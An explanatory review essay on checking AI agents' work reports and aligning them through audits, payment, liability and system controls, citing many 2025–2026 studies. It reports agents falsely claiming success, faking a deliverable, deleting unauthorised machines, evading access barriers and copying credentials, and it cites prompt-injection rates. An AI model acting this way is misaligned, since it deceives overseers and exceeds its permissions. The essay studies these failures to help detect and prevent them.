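A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored about 0.83. If people could review only a tenth of the conversations, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. It took about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge took about four seconds. But half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms, and it learned patterns of wording without checking facts. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.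 When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found a similar leniency in real coding sessions. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the log supported each of the agent's claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, compared with 36% in the manual check. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

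FaithDetector did much better than these judges, but it also used a newer and stronger model. That study's baseline did fairly well with a one-sentence request, which suggests the model accounts for a good part of the improvement. The studies use different data and scores, so comparing them can't show how much. Asking for evidence with every verdict should make confident wording less persuasive, and lets a person check the verdict. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether FaithDetector would miss a false claim rewritten to sound more confident.

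### Checking against the outcome or the plan

Advani judged success by the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has issued a refund and the database contains no refund, the claim is false, however convincing the conversation looks. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were marked "success". That figure comes from older models and excludes agent designs that never admitted failure.

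This method needs a known correct outcome, which benchmarks provide and ordinary tasks often don't. It also wouldn't help with the 40-file review, because reading files doesn't change the project, whether the subagent read 12 of them or 20. And an agent can reach the right outcome in the wrong way, for example by skipping a required policy check. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found such violations in 27% to 78% of the apparent successes they examined.

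Another approach compares what an agent planned with what it did. SPADE-Bench (Smyth et al., 2026) measures how far an agent's tool calls depart from its declared plan. It uses simulated tools and puts the agent under pressure. If the second subagent had planned to read 20 files, this comparison would have revealed the problem.

But agents also change their plans for good reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 2,646 coding sessions with a stated plan and found that agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. How far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change its code.

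They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. Part of this result follows from how they measured it. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its report can't match the plan better than it matches the actions. Still, when a subagent abandons its plan, the orchestrator has a reason to check its report, even if the change was sensible.

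### Making the evidence easier to follow

Some tools help a person check a report without giving a verdict. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs alongside an agent and turns its trace into a graph. The software first saves the messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups them into steps and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

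In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a Python library and reported that its tests had passed. The graph separated the test run for the main function from the run for an error case that the agent added later, so the reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

Kim and colleagues give two demonstrations of LEDGER but don't measure whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A model chooses the links, and some may be wrong or missing, so the interface keeps the original records available. In the 40-file review, the graph might link "20 files reviewed" to the 12 files the subagent opened, and a reviewer who didn't count them could mistake the link for support.

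An agent can also supply the links itself. In *TRACER* (2026), the agent gives the tool result that supports each sentence of its answer and marks the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. The checker then doesn't have to search for the evidence. But the agent still chooses which evidence to show, and 12 genuine excerpts wouldn't prove that it had read 20 files.

### What a trace can't settle

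Claims that can't be judged true or false can make an agent's record look better than it is. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 477 versions of everyday tasks, such as handling email or returning a purchase, with added pressures that might lead them to mislead the user. A model compared each agent's reports with what the agent had seen and done by that point, and could answer "uncertain".

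It judged GPT-6 Astra misleading in 7 of 405 runs, or 1.73%. But it reached no clear verdict on the other 72 runs, so the rate across all 477 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%. For Claude Opus 5, it found no misleading reports in 472 runs and left only five undecided, so that result is much more certain. An orchestrator that treated every undecided claim as true would miss this difference in certainty. It could instead ask for the missing record or have someone repeat that part of the work.

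Claim-by-claim checks also miss what the report leaves out. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in 11. Most omissions are probably harmless, but a subagent that listed two faults and said nothing about coverage could leave eight files unread without making a false claim. To catch this, the checker has to work from the brief as well as the report. If the brief asked for 20 files, the checker should look for evidence that the subagent read all 20, even if the report doesn't mention the number.

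A report can also be accurate when the agents did the wrong work. If the orchestrator had told the subagents to skim, a report that they skimmed would match the trace, even though the user wanted a careful review.

Judging only the result has the opposite weakness. In one of the *AgentDecept* tasks, the user asked an agent to forward an email containing a return label, but the label was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another wrote a text file, sent it as the label, and reported that it had sent a printable return label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. Principals therefore have to check both whether the report is true and whether the work is what they wanted.

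### Who writes the record?

A check against the trace is only as reliable as the trace. Smyth and colleagues note that agents have sometimes falsified records of their own work, but a record can also mislead if it is incomplete.

Zhao and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every external email its agent sends. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so a checker who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. Calling the claim that the rule was followed "supported" would be wrong in the second history, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable."

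A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log's entries, but not that the log contains every action. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A technique for detecting later changes to the log caught none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

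For the company with the email rule, the mail server could provide the separate record. If the server logged an email from the agent and the complete approval log contained no approval for it, that one email would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the company would need evidence that every email passed through the server and that a person approved each one.

In the 40-file review, the software that runs the subagent produces the trace, not the subagent itself, so the trace is enough to catch a subagent that only writes an inaccurate report. If another company ran the subagent, though, that company might control both the software and the trace. The user could then keep the files on their own server and log each request for one. That log would show that nobody had requested eight of the files, but not how carefully the subagent had read the other 12.

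## Can payment or liability induce agents to do the hidden work?

A user who can't observe how carefully a subagent reads its files could still try to encourage careful reading through payment or liability. The firm that runs the subagent might respond, because it has revenue to lose. The model might respond too, if its behaviour changes with what the user offers. It's also possible that neither will, since a model that stops early out of habit won't necessarily read on because of a bonus, and its firm may not know there is a problem. Firms are the clearest case, because their hidden choices directly affect their profits.

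### Selling one model and running another

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, at a higher rate for better models. A company can therefore profit by running a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Contracts with paid inspections are meant to solve this problem. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the practice model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* The replacement may be a smaller model, or the same model with its weights rounded to save memory. Some companies may do this only to reduce the load on a busy server, but the customer still doesn't get the model they paid for.

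Simple checks often fail. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' writing from that of the rounded versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at most, and the company can secretly instruct it to give a different name. A company can also use the substitute for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are stronger evidence, but many companies don't release them. Special hardware could prove which model ran, if the company agreed to install it.

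Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer models like GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested eight models from each of three popular ones. They used fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its answers to a set of chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

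Saving money doesn't explain all of these results. In two of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores fell sharply, matched the right model at all three resellers. The resellers may have run it with different settings, or the fingerprints may be wrong. In a test on six services whose models the researchers knew, fingerprinting flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a match to a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof. Their results are weak evidence about official providers, which have more to lose.

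Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit for it. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the provider's answers is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the improbability of all the answers together, so the auditor first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very improbable.

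With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the audit wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. For one substitute, a version of the advertised model's previous release, the results depended heavily on the settings. With short answers and fixed settings, the audit caught it 42% of the time when it answered 10% of requests and 78% of the time when it answered 25%. With longer answers and the provider's default settings, those figures fell to about zero and 7%. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude. Another audit, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged a swapped model in 78% of cases and an honest change of settings in 8%.

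The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on these rates. By the same calculation as for scheming, if an audit is certain to happen and has a 69% chance of detecting cheating, a loss of 0.45 times the gain is enough. If there is only a 1% chance of an audit, the loss has to be about 144 times the gain. A large provider might lose that much business in a scandal, but an anonymous reseller could close and reopen under another name.

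### Padding the bill

A provider can also run the right model and overstate how much work it did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can break into tokens in several ways. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way and can't tell which tokens the model produced.

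The researchers treat this as moral hazard, but unlike in the textbook case, the agent sets the terms of payment. They considered making providers publish the probability of each token so that customers could challenge an implausible split. Under that rule, finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without it. The researchers wrote a simple program to find such overcharges, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it.

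Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. If tokens average four characters, a provider that charges $10 per million tokens could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same. The bill would then no longer depend on how the provider split the text into tokens. They prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that price tokens in proportion to their number of characters remove the incentive to misreport.

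Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making its answers longer or using a cheaper model. It also wouldn't help much with hidden reasoning that the provider bills for, because the customer can't count characters they never see. An outside auditor may be able to detect false token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a method that, in tests on several open models, detected a dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 outputs, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest one below 5%.

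### Paying a share of the result

In the 40-file review, neither per-token payment nor a flat fee depends on the quality of the work. If the user pays by the token, each further file adds to the bill, so the second subagent's firm has no financial reason to stop at 12 files, but it does have one to make the review longer than necessary. With a flat fee, the firm saves money by skipping files.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a payment that induces the agent to do the hidden work. The principal gives the agent a share α of the value of the finished work. The agent then secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend. The agent keeps the profit, so it is easiest to think of as a firm. The principal sees the quality of the work for free, unlike in the contracts with paid inspections.

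More tokens improve the work, but each adds less than the one before. The value of the work after x tokens is

M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the value of the best work the model can do and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the agent's profit is

αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

The very first token earns the agent αMk. Starting work is worthwhile only if this is more than c, so the share has to exceed an activation threshold:

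τ = c / (Mk)

Above that threshold, the agent keeps adding tokens until the next one would earn exactly what it costs. That happens at

x = ln(α/τ) / k

The finished work is then worth M(1 − τ/α), and the principal keeps

(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α)

A larger share induces better work but leaves the principal less of the work's value. With a single model available, the best compromise is α = √τ.

For example, suppose the model's best work is worth $100, k is 0.001 and a token costs 0.4 cents. The threshold τ is 0.04, so the principal should offer the agent 20%. The agent spends about 1,609 tokens and produces work worth $80. The principal keeps $64, and the agent has $9.56 left after paying for the tokens. In the first best, the agent would spend about 3,219 tokens and produce work worth $96, and the two parties together would have $83.12 left after paying for the tokens.

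The hidden choice of effort therefore destroys $9.56 of surplus, which is 11.5% of the first best. In general, the share of surplus lost is

√τ × h(√τ) / h(τ), where h(z) = 1 − z + z ln z

This is 7.1% when τ is 0.01 and 19.0% when τ is 0.25, so incentives work better when tokens are cheap relative to the value of the work.

Sreenivas and Larson call the lost surplus the agency cost. The principal loses twice as much, $19.12 or 23%, because in the first best it would also have kept what the agent now takes as profit. The profit equals the lost surplus only because of the curve Sreenivas and Larson chose. The principal could avoid the whole loss by selling the job to the agent for $83.12 and letting it keep all the value. The agent would then choose the best number of tokens out of self-interest. But it would need the money in advance and would bear all the risk of the work turning out badly.

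A middleman makes the loss worse. Suppose the user pays an orchestrator's firm a share of the work's value, and that firm keeps part of it and passes the rest to the subagent's firm, which does the work. By the same calculation, the user's best offer is now 25%, and the orchestrator's firm does best by keeping 15% and passing on 10%. Because the subagent's firm gets only 10%, it does work worth only $60, and the user keeps $45 instead of $64. The orchestrator adds nothing in this example, so a useful one could make up for some of the loss.

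#### When a better model is available

The agent may also have to choose between a cheap model and a better one that costs more per token. If the cheap model has the lower activation threshold, an agent with a small share uses it. Above a larger share, called the switching threshold, the agent earns more with the better model. The number of tokens also changes abruptly at that threshold. If the better model has the lower activation threshold, the agent always uses it.

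The principal may not want to pay enough to make the agent switch to a better model. Suppose the cheap model's best work is worth $60 and its τ is 0.02, while the better model's is worth $100 and its τ is 0.1. In the first best, the better model produces a surplus of $67 and the cheap one $54. But the agent won't use the better model unless it gets about 54.5% of the value, which leaves the principal with $37. Because the choice of model is hidden, the principal does better to offer 14%, accept the cheap model and keep $44.

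Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small open models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. The curve fitted well once they allowed for the tokens a model uses before it gets any answers right. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the mathematics questions levelled off at 82%, compared with 50% for the 1B version.

They then had a learning algorithm choose a model and a token budget over 2,000 rounds, for various shares of the value. The share at which it switched models was mostly within 10% to 15% of the theoretical prediction. With the two Llama models, for example, it switched at 0.409 instead of 0.367. In the four pairings where theory predicted no switch, it always chose the predicted model. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, learned to offer a share close to the best one.

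The results support the mathematics more than they support any prediction about real markets. The researchers chose most of the prices so that a switching threshold would exist, and they ran each experiment with one random seed. The algorithm is also designed to respond to profit.

They tried language models in the same role. Each model was given the prices, the share on offer, the results of its last 20 choices and an instruction to maximise profit. Three large open models all chose the better model more often as the share rose. But two of them chose it too often at low shares, and all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Because the models were told to maximise profit, these results don't show whether an incentive would affect a model without that instruction.

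### Promising a model a bonus

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared promising a model a reward with giving it more resources. The experiment used 60 tasks, in four groups of 15, with answers a program could check. In the hardest group, the agent had to find a 90-minute slot that suited several people's calendars. Half the runs used neutral instructions, and the other half added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success.

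Half of the runs with each wording used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with one attempt and 1,200 thinking tokens. In the other half, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,000 thinking tokens. All the tasks in that half also got an outside check and, if the first answer was wrong, a second attempt with feedback. Each task ran once under each of the four combinations, for 240 runs in all.

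| Instructions | Resources | Tasks solved (of 60) | Scheduling tasks solved (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Basic | 54 | 9 |
| Promised bonus | Basic | 52 | 8 |
| Neutral | Extra | 60 | 15 |
| Promised bonus | Extra | 60 | 15 |

The promise had no detectable effect (p = 0.62 with basic resources). Extra resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% with neutral instructions. The overall improvement with that wording had a p-value of 0.032. (The paper's abstract gives 0.008, which is the figure for the runs with the promised bonus.)

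This is weak evidence that promises never work. The model with basic resources already solved every task outside the scheduling group, so a promise could have helped with only six tasks. With one run of each task, a modest effect would have been easy to miss. Su also did not test whether a promise makes agents do tedious work that nobody can see, since a program checked every answer. An agent falsely claimed success in only one run. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025), however, cites a study in which offering a model a tip improved its performance.

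#### Extra resources as an incentive

The extra resources helped, but they weren't much of an incentive. If a goldmine owner buys her worker a better shovel, he digs up more gold but is no more willing to work. The experiment also used a different model for scheduling, which is like hiring a stronger worker for the hard jobs. Because the experiment changed the model, the budget, the checking and the number of attempts all at once, it can't show which of them mattered.

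The improvement isn't the effect of an incentive by Su's own definition either. That definition requires a reward that the principal controls, that depends on verified results, and that changes what the agent can do or gain. The experiment allocated resources by the value of each task, not by the agent's past performance. A better test would give one group of agents a larger budget only after good verified work, and give another group the same budget unconditionally. If the first group did better, the difference would be due to the condition.

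A subagent that carries nothing over from one task to the next can't benefit from a reward such as a larger budget next week. Su argues that agents with lasting memories and roles have more to lose from poor work, and proposes software that would track their records and adjust their budgets and permissions.

So far, Su has tested the full system only in simulation, where it raised the value per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of success claims that were false from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su wrote the rules for the simulated agents' responses, so the results can't show that language models would respond to rewards. Even in the simulation, most of the gain came from matching each task with the right model and permissions. Removing the benefit of a long relationship changed the result by only 0.1%.

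In the real experiment, an attempt with extra resources cost 4.8 times as much as a basic one, assuming that a token from the stronger model costs four times as much as one from the weaker. Value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. By that measure, extra resources would be worthwhile only if the basic agent succeeded less than about 21% of the time. A user who cares about the total gain would instead compare the added value with the added cost. If a correct schedule is worth $5 and the basic attempt costs one cent, raising the success rate from 60% to 100% adds an average of $2 of value for less than four cents.

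### Rewarding only what shows

Even a firm that responds to money may put its effort into the wrong work. In their 1991 paper on multitask principal-agent problems, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a bonus for measurable work can be worse than no bonus, because it can draw effort away from work that isn't measured. Paying teachers by test scores can backfire for the same reason.

Suppose the subagent's firm is willing to spend $10 on computing for the review in return for a fixed fee. It divides the money as the user asks, with $5 for opening and reading files, which the log records, and $5 for thinking about what they contain. Both are necessary, so suppose the review's value is four times the product of the two amounts, or $100. If the user now adds a small bonus for each file in the log, the firm earns most by spending all $10 on opening files. The log then lists more files,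 but the review is worth nothing because the firm spent nothing on thinking about them.

The result depends on the agent being willing to do some useful work without a bonus. If it would otherwise do nothing, as the mine worker would, the user has less to lose by offering one. A trained language model usually does a good deal of work without any reward, so offering it a bonus may be riskier than offering none, because the bonus could distort its effort.

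Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also supports giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. A user could pay one firm by the file for summaries that are easy to check, and pay another a flat fee to judge the security of the code. The second firm would have no measurable task to draw effort away from that judgement, but the flat fee wouldn't give it a reason to judge carefully.

### When several agents produce one result

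Paying for results also requires determining who was responsible for them. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) examines teams in which only the joint output is visible. Suppose two firms run subagents that review files, and the user splits the full value of the work equally between the firms. Each properly reviewed file is worth $10 and costs the firm that reviews it $6 in computing. A firm that reviews one more file pays the whole $6 but gets only $5, so neither firm reviews any, even though each file would produce a surplus of $4. With more firms, each one's share is smaller and the problem is worse.

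Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the team generally solves this. An outsider who can withhold payment from everyone helps. The user could pay each firm $150 if all 40 files were properly reviewed and nothing otherwise. If each firm expects the other to do its part, each spends $120 reviewing its own 20 files and makes $30, and the user keeps $100.

But a firm that expects the other to skip files has no reason to do its own. Careful firms would also often go unpaid because of someone else's honest mistake. If ten subagents each do their part properly 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Firms would demand a higher price for that risk.

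It is often easier to tell who skipped work in an AI system than in a human team, because each agent has its own trace. In the 40-file review, the user could withhold payment from the firm whose subagent skipped eight files. Assigning blame is harder when agents work on the same thing. If five agents edit one program and it later fails, the log may show every edit but not which agent was careless.

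### Making someone pay for the harm

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, but a missed security fault may also harm the customers who use the software. Liability gives firms a reason to consider that harm. Suppose a missed fault would cost customers $1,000, and a $20 check would cut the chance of missing one from 5% to 1%. The check prevents $40 of expected harm, so a firm that has to compensate customers will run it if the customers can show who caused the harm. If they can show this in only one case in three, the firm will skip the check, because it saves the firm about $13 in expected compensation and costs $20.

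Gabison and Xian examine how US law might apply to systems of AI agents. If a court treats the software as a product, it usually applies strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. If the court treats it as a service, the provider usually pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability gives a firm more reason to do hidden work, because the firm gains from any check that prevents more harm than it costs. Under the reasonable care standard, the firm gains mainly from checks that a court would expect and could find out about.

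The user may also be liable, because a principal can be negligent in choosing or supervising an agent. More supervision is necessary when the risk is greater. Gabison and Xian say that an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. When the user's agent hands work to other agents, they think a court is more likely to treat a bad choice of subagent as a failure of supervision.

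They also argue that making only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. That claim seems too strong if different firms supply the subagents. If the orchestrator's firm has to pay for subagents' mistakes, it has reason to use better subagents or to demand contracts that make their suppliers share the cost. But the claim is right if the firm can't tell good subagents from bad ones or has no power over their suppliers.

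When a court can't separate the causes of a harm, it may hold each party liable for all of it. The victim can then recover the full amount from any one of them. Like the all-or-nothing payment for a team, this rule has the drawback that a careful firm may pay for a careless one. Courts may also infer carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too opaque to examine. Both rules would give a careful firm a reason to keep records of what its agents did.

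#### The legal duties of an agent

Much of this law developed for human agents, who owe their principals certain duties. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can't meet four of the main duties under US law.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | A problem for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the principal | The provider can build in its own commercial interests |
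| Disclosure | Report what the principal would want to know | An agent may not know what it has done or how it reached an answer |
| Care | Meet the standard of a competent professional | Performance varies between runs, and no professional standard exists |
| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | Agents miss instructions and may not recognise who is giving them |

The paper cites incidents in which agents failed in these ways. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, but it had removed them only from a file, and they were still in its context window. Another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Some incidents involved outsiders, including a person who gained administrator access by copying the owner's display name. These cases show that AI agents can fail badly, but not how often they do, and human agents also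 break their duties.

The argument is stronger on what happens after a breach. A human agent who cheats a client can lose money, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has none of these, so Cheong and colleagues conclude that making the agent liable wouldn't make it safer. Liability would have to fall on the firms behind it. But one company may train the model, another run it and a third build the agent, while the user writes the instructions. An outsider without access to their records may be unable to tell which of them caused a failure.

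Employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of the job. Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI agents poorly, because courts decide what falls within a job partly by considering human failings and personal motives. They suggest keeping the rule's purpose of placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk. Legislators could give each company in the chain its own duties, as the EU's AI Act does. For some kinds of harm, they could impose strict liability or require the company that holds the records to prove it wasn't at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help victims who lack evidence.

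A company that has to disprove fault can no longer benefit from keeping its agents' work hidden. But a court can make a firm pay only if it can find the firm and the firm has money. Of the 17 unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

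## Which changes to systems and training reduce the loss?

A developer who controls the software that runs the agents can change it directly instead of relying on payment or liability. In the 40-file review, the simplest change would be to stop letting subagents choose which files to open. A short program could open all 40 in turn and send each to a model with the same question. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to consider a fixed workflow like this before they use an autonomous agent.

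If the program controlled the workflow, a subagent could not leave files unread by stopping early, though the model might still read some carelessly. But a fixed workflow suits only tasks whose steps someone can list beforehand. A security reviewer who finds a suspicious function often has to trace it through other files and can't know in advance which ones. Developers use agents for that kind of work and have to limit the loss in other ways.

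### Which control suits which failure?

Reid and colleagues match controls to the failures that can occur when one organisation runs all the agents. The table gives a selection.

| Failure | What happens | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding at a handover | An agent guesses a detail that the sender left out | Fixed forms for handovers, clear roles, instructions to ask when something is unclear |
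| Spreading errors | An agent accepts an earlier agent's mistake as valid input | A check of the final result against the user's original request, a mix of models |
| False consensus | Agents agree on a wrong answer | A mix of models and prompts, first answers written in isolation |
| Drift from the facts | Agents treat something that one of them invented as real | Regular checks against outside sources, labels that show where shared files came from |
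| Leaked information | One user's data turns up in work for another | Separate contexts, as little data as possible for each agent |
| Unclear cause | Nobody can tell which agent caused an outcome | A full log of actions and handovers |

Fixed forms for passing on requests are among the controls they rate most highly. In their example, a worker asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the airport field would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

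Forms can also do harm. Guo and colleagues found that three models hid far more failures when they had to answer in a fixed format. A form for file reviews should therefore have an entry for files the subagent couldn't open or didn't read.

An incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, supports labelling shared files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were the exported list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading.

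Reliable agents early in the chain may matter more than checks later on. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of systems in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Reid and colleagues base their recommendations on other people's research and on talks with industry. They don't measure how much each control reduces the loss. Many of the controls also depend on one organisation being able to impose them, but when agents belong to several organisations, each can impose controls only on its own agents.

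### Splitting work until someone can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code). Both sides also agree beforehand on how to verify the work, how often to report progress and what happens if either side breaks the agreement. The rule is part of a framework that the three Google DeepMind researchers describe but don't build or test.

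An orchestrator that followed this rule couldn't ask a subagent to "review these 20 files for security faults", because it can't verify that the review found every fault. It might instead ask for every line that builds a database query from text a user typed. A program could independently find many of those lines and compare its list with the subagent's. Judging whether each query is safe would be a separate task, and someone might verify the result by attacking a test copy of the software.

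The rule doesn't help with kinds of fault that nobody thought to ask about, and splitting the work can hide faults that were visible in the whole. Some defects planted in OverclaimBench depend on several files, and Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model didn't report them if any of the necessary files was missing. If an orchestrator sent each file to a different subagent, it would miss these defects even if every subagent did perfect work, unless some agent then looked at the files together.

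Splitting tasks, negotiating terms and verifying results uses computing power, so Tomašev and colleagues propose skipping these steps for short, low-risk tasks. Each extra handover also creates another chance to lose information.

Each agent answers to whoever delegated to it, so the orchestrator answers to the user for the whole task, including the parts it gave to a subagent. The orchestrator has to verify the subagent's work and send the user a signed record of that verification with the final result. The user checks the orchestrator's own work and whether it checked the subagent's. If a missed fault causes a loss, the user claims compensation from the orchestrator's side, which can then claim from the subagent's. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the user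 for new authority.

The scheme's weak point is the orchestrator's record, which is another work report. A signature proves who issued the record but not that it is true. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, so the scheme relies on checks that orchestrators don't yet do dependably. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify an orchestrator's monitoring.

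They also propose treating work that is hard to verify as successful unless the principal challenges it within a set period. Both sides put up money before a panel decides the dispute. The user in the 40-file review would not have challenged the work, because nothing in the report looked wrong.

### Giving each agent less authority

Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to pass on only the permissions that the delegated part of its task needs, so that authority shrinks at each handover. A subagent that reviews 20 files needs to read them, but not to change them, open the other 20 or connect to the internet. If one file contained a planted instruction to send the code to an outsider, a subagent without a network connection couldn't carry it out even if it tried.

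Models still sometimes follow planted instructions. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against the model at least once in 8.5% of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Narrow permissions can also limit an agent's own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It may also have destroyed some unsaved work. Limiting its permissions to the three named machines would have blocked this.

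The software has to enforce the limits, because an agent may try to get around them. OpenAI tested how models react to barriers such as an "access denied" error, mostly in low-stakes situations. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another internal case, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. Developers also can't rely on orchestrators to set narrow limits for other agents. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed, though it says this is very rare.

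A softer limit is to make agents ask for approval before they take risky actions. In deliberately difficult tests with workplace software, OpenAI told models when to get the user's approval. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Approval requests take up the user's attention, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many may start approving them without looking.

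Developers can restrict information in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit privacy instructions. They recommend giving an agent only the data it may pass on. But subagents need context to do good work. If an orchestrator doesn't mention that the user is most worried about the login code, the subagent may spend its effort on the wrong files.

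Restricting a subagent's permissions limits the harm it can do, but doesn't make it finish the job. For example, the subagent that stopped after 12 files stayed well within its permissions.

### Returning evidence with the result

The orchestrator could make unfinished work easier to spot by requiring one entry for each file. Each entry would contain the file's hash, a line quoted from the file, and a result, which would be the faults found, "none found" or "not read". A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

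In the 40-file review, the second subagent could fill in 12 entries from what it had read. For the other eight, it would have to open the files, write "not read" or invent a line. A simple program that compared the quoted lines with the files would catch the invented ones. The user would then either get a more complete review or learn which files to send out again.

Different kinds of evidence prove different things.

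| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Which version of the file the subagent's tools handled | Whether any of its contents reached the model |
| Quoted line | That this line reached the subagent | Whether the rest did |
| Test output | How the code behaved in that test | How it behaves in other conditions |
| Lines that contain a fault | That the fault exists, once someone has read them | Whether there are other faults |

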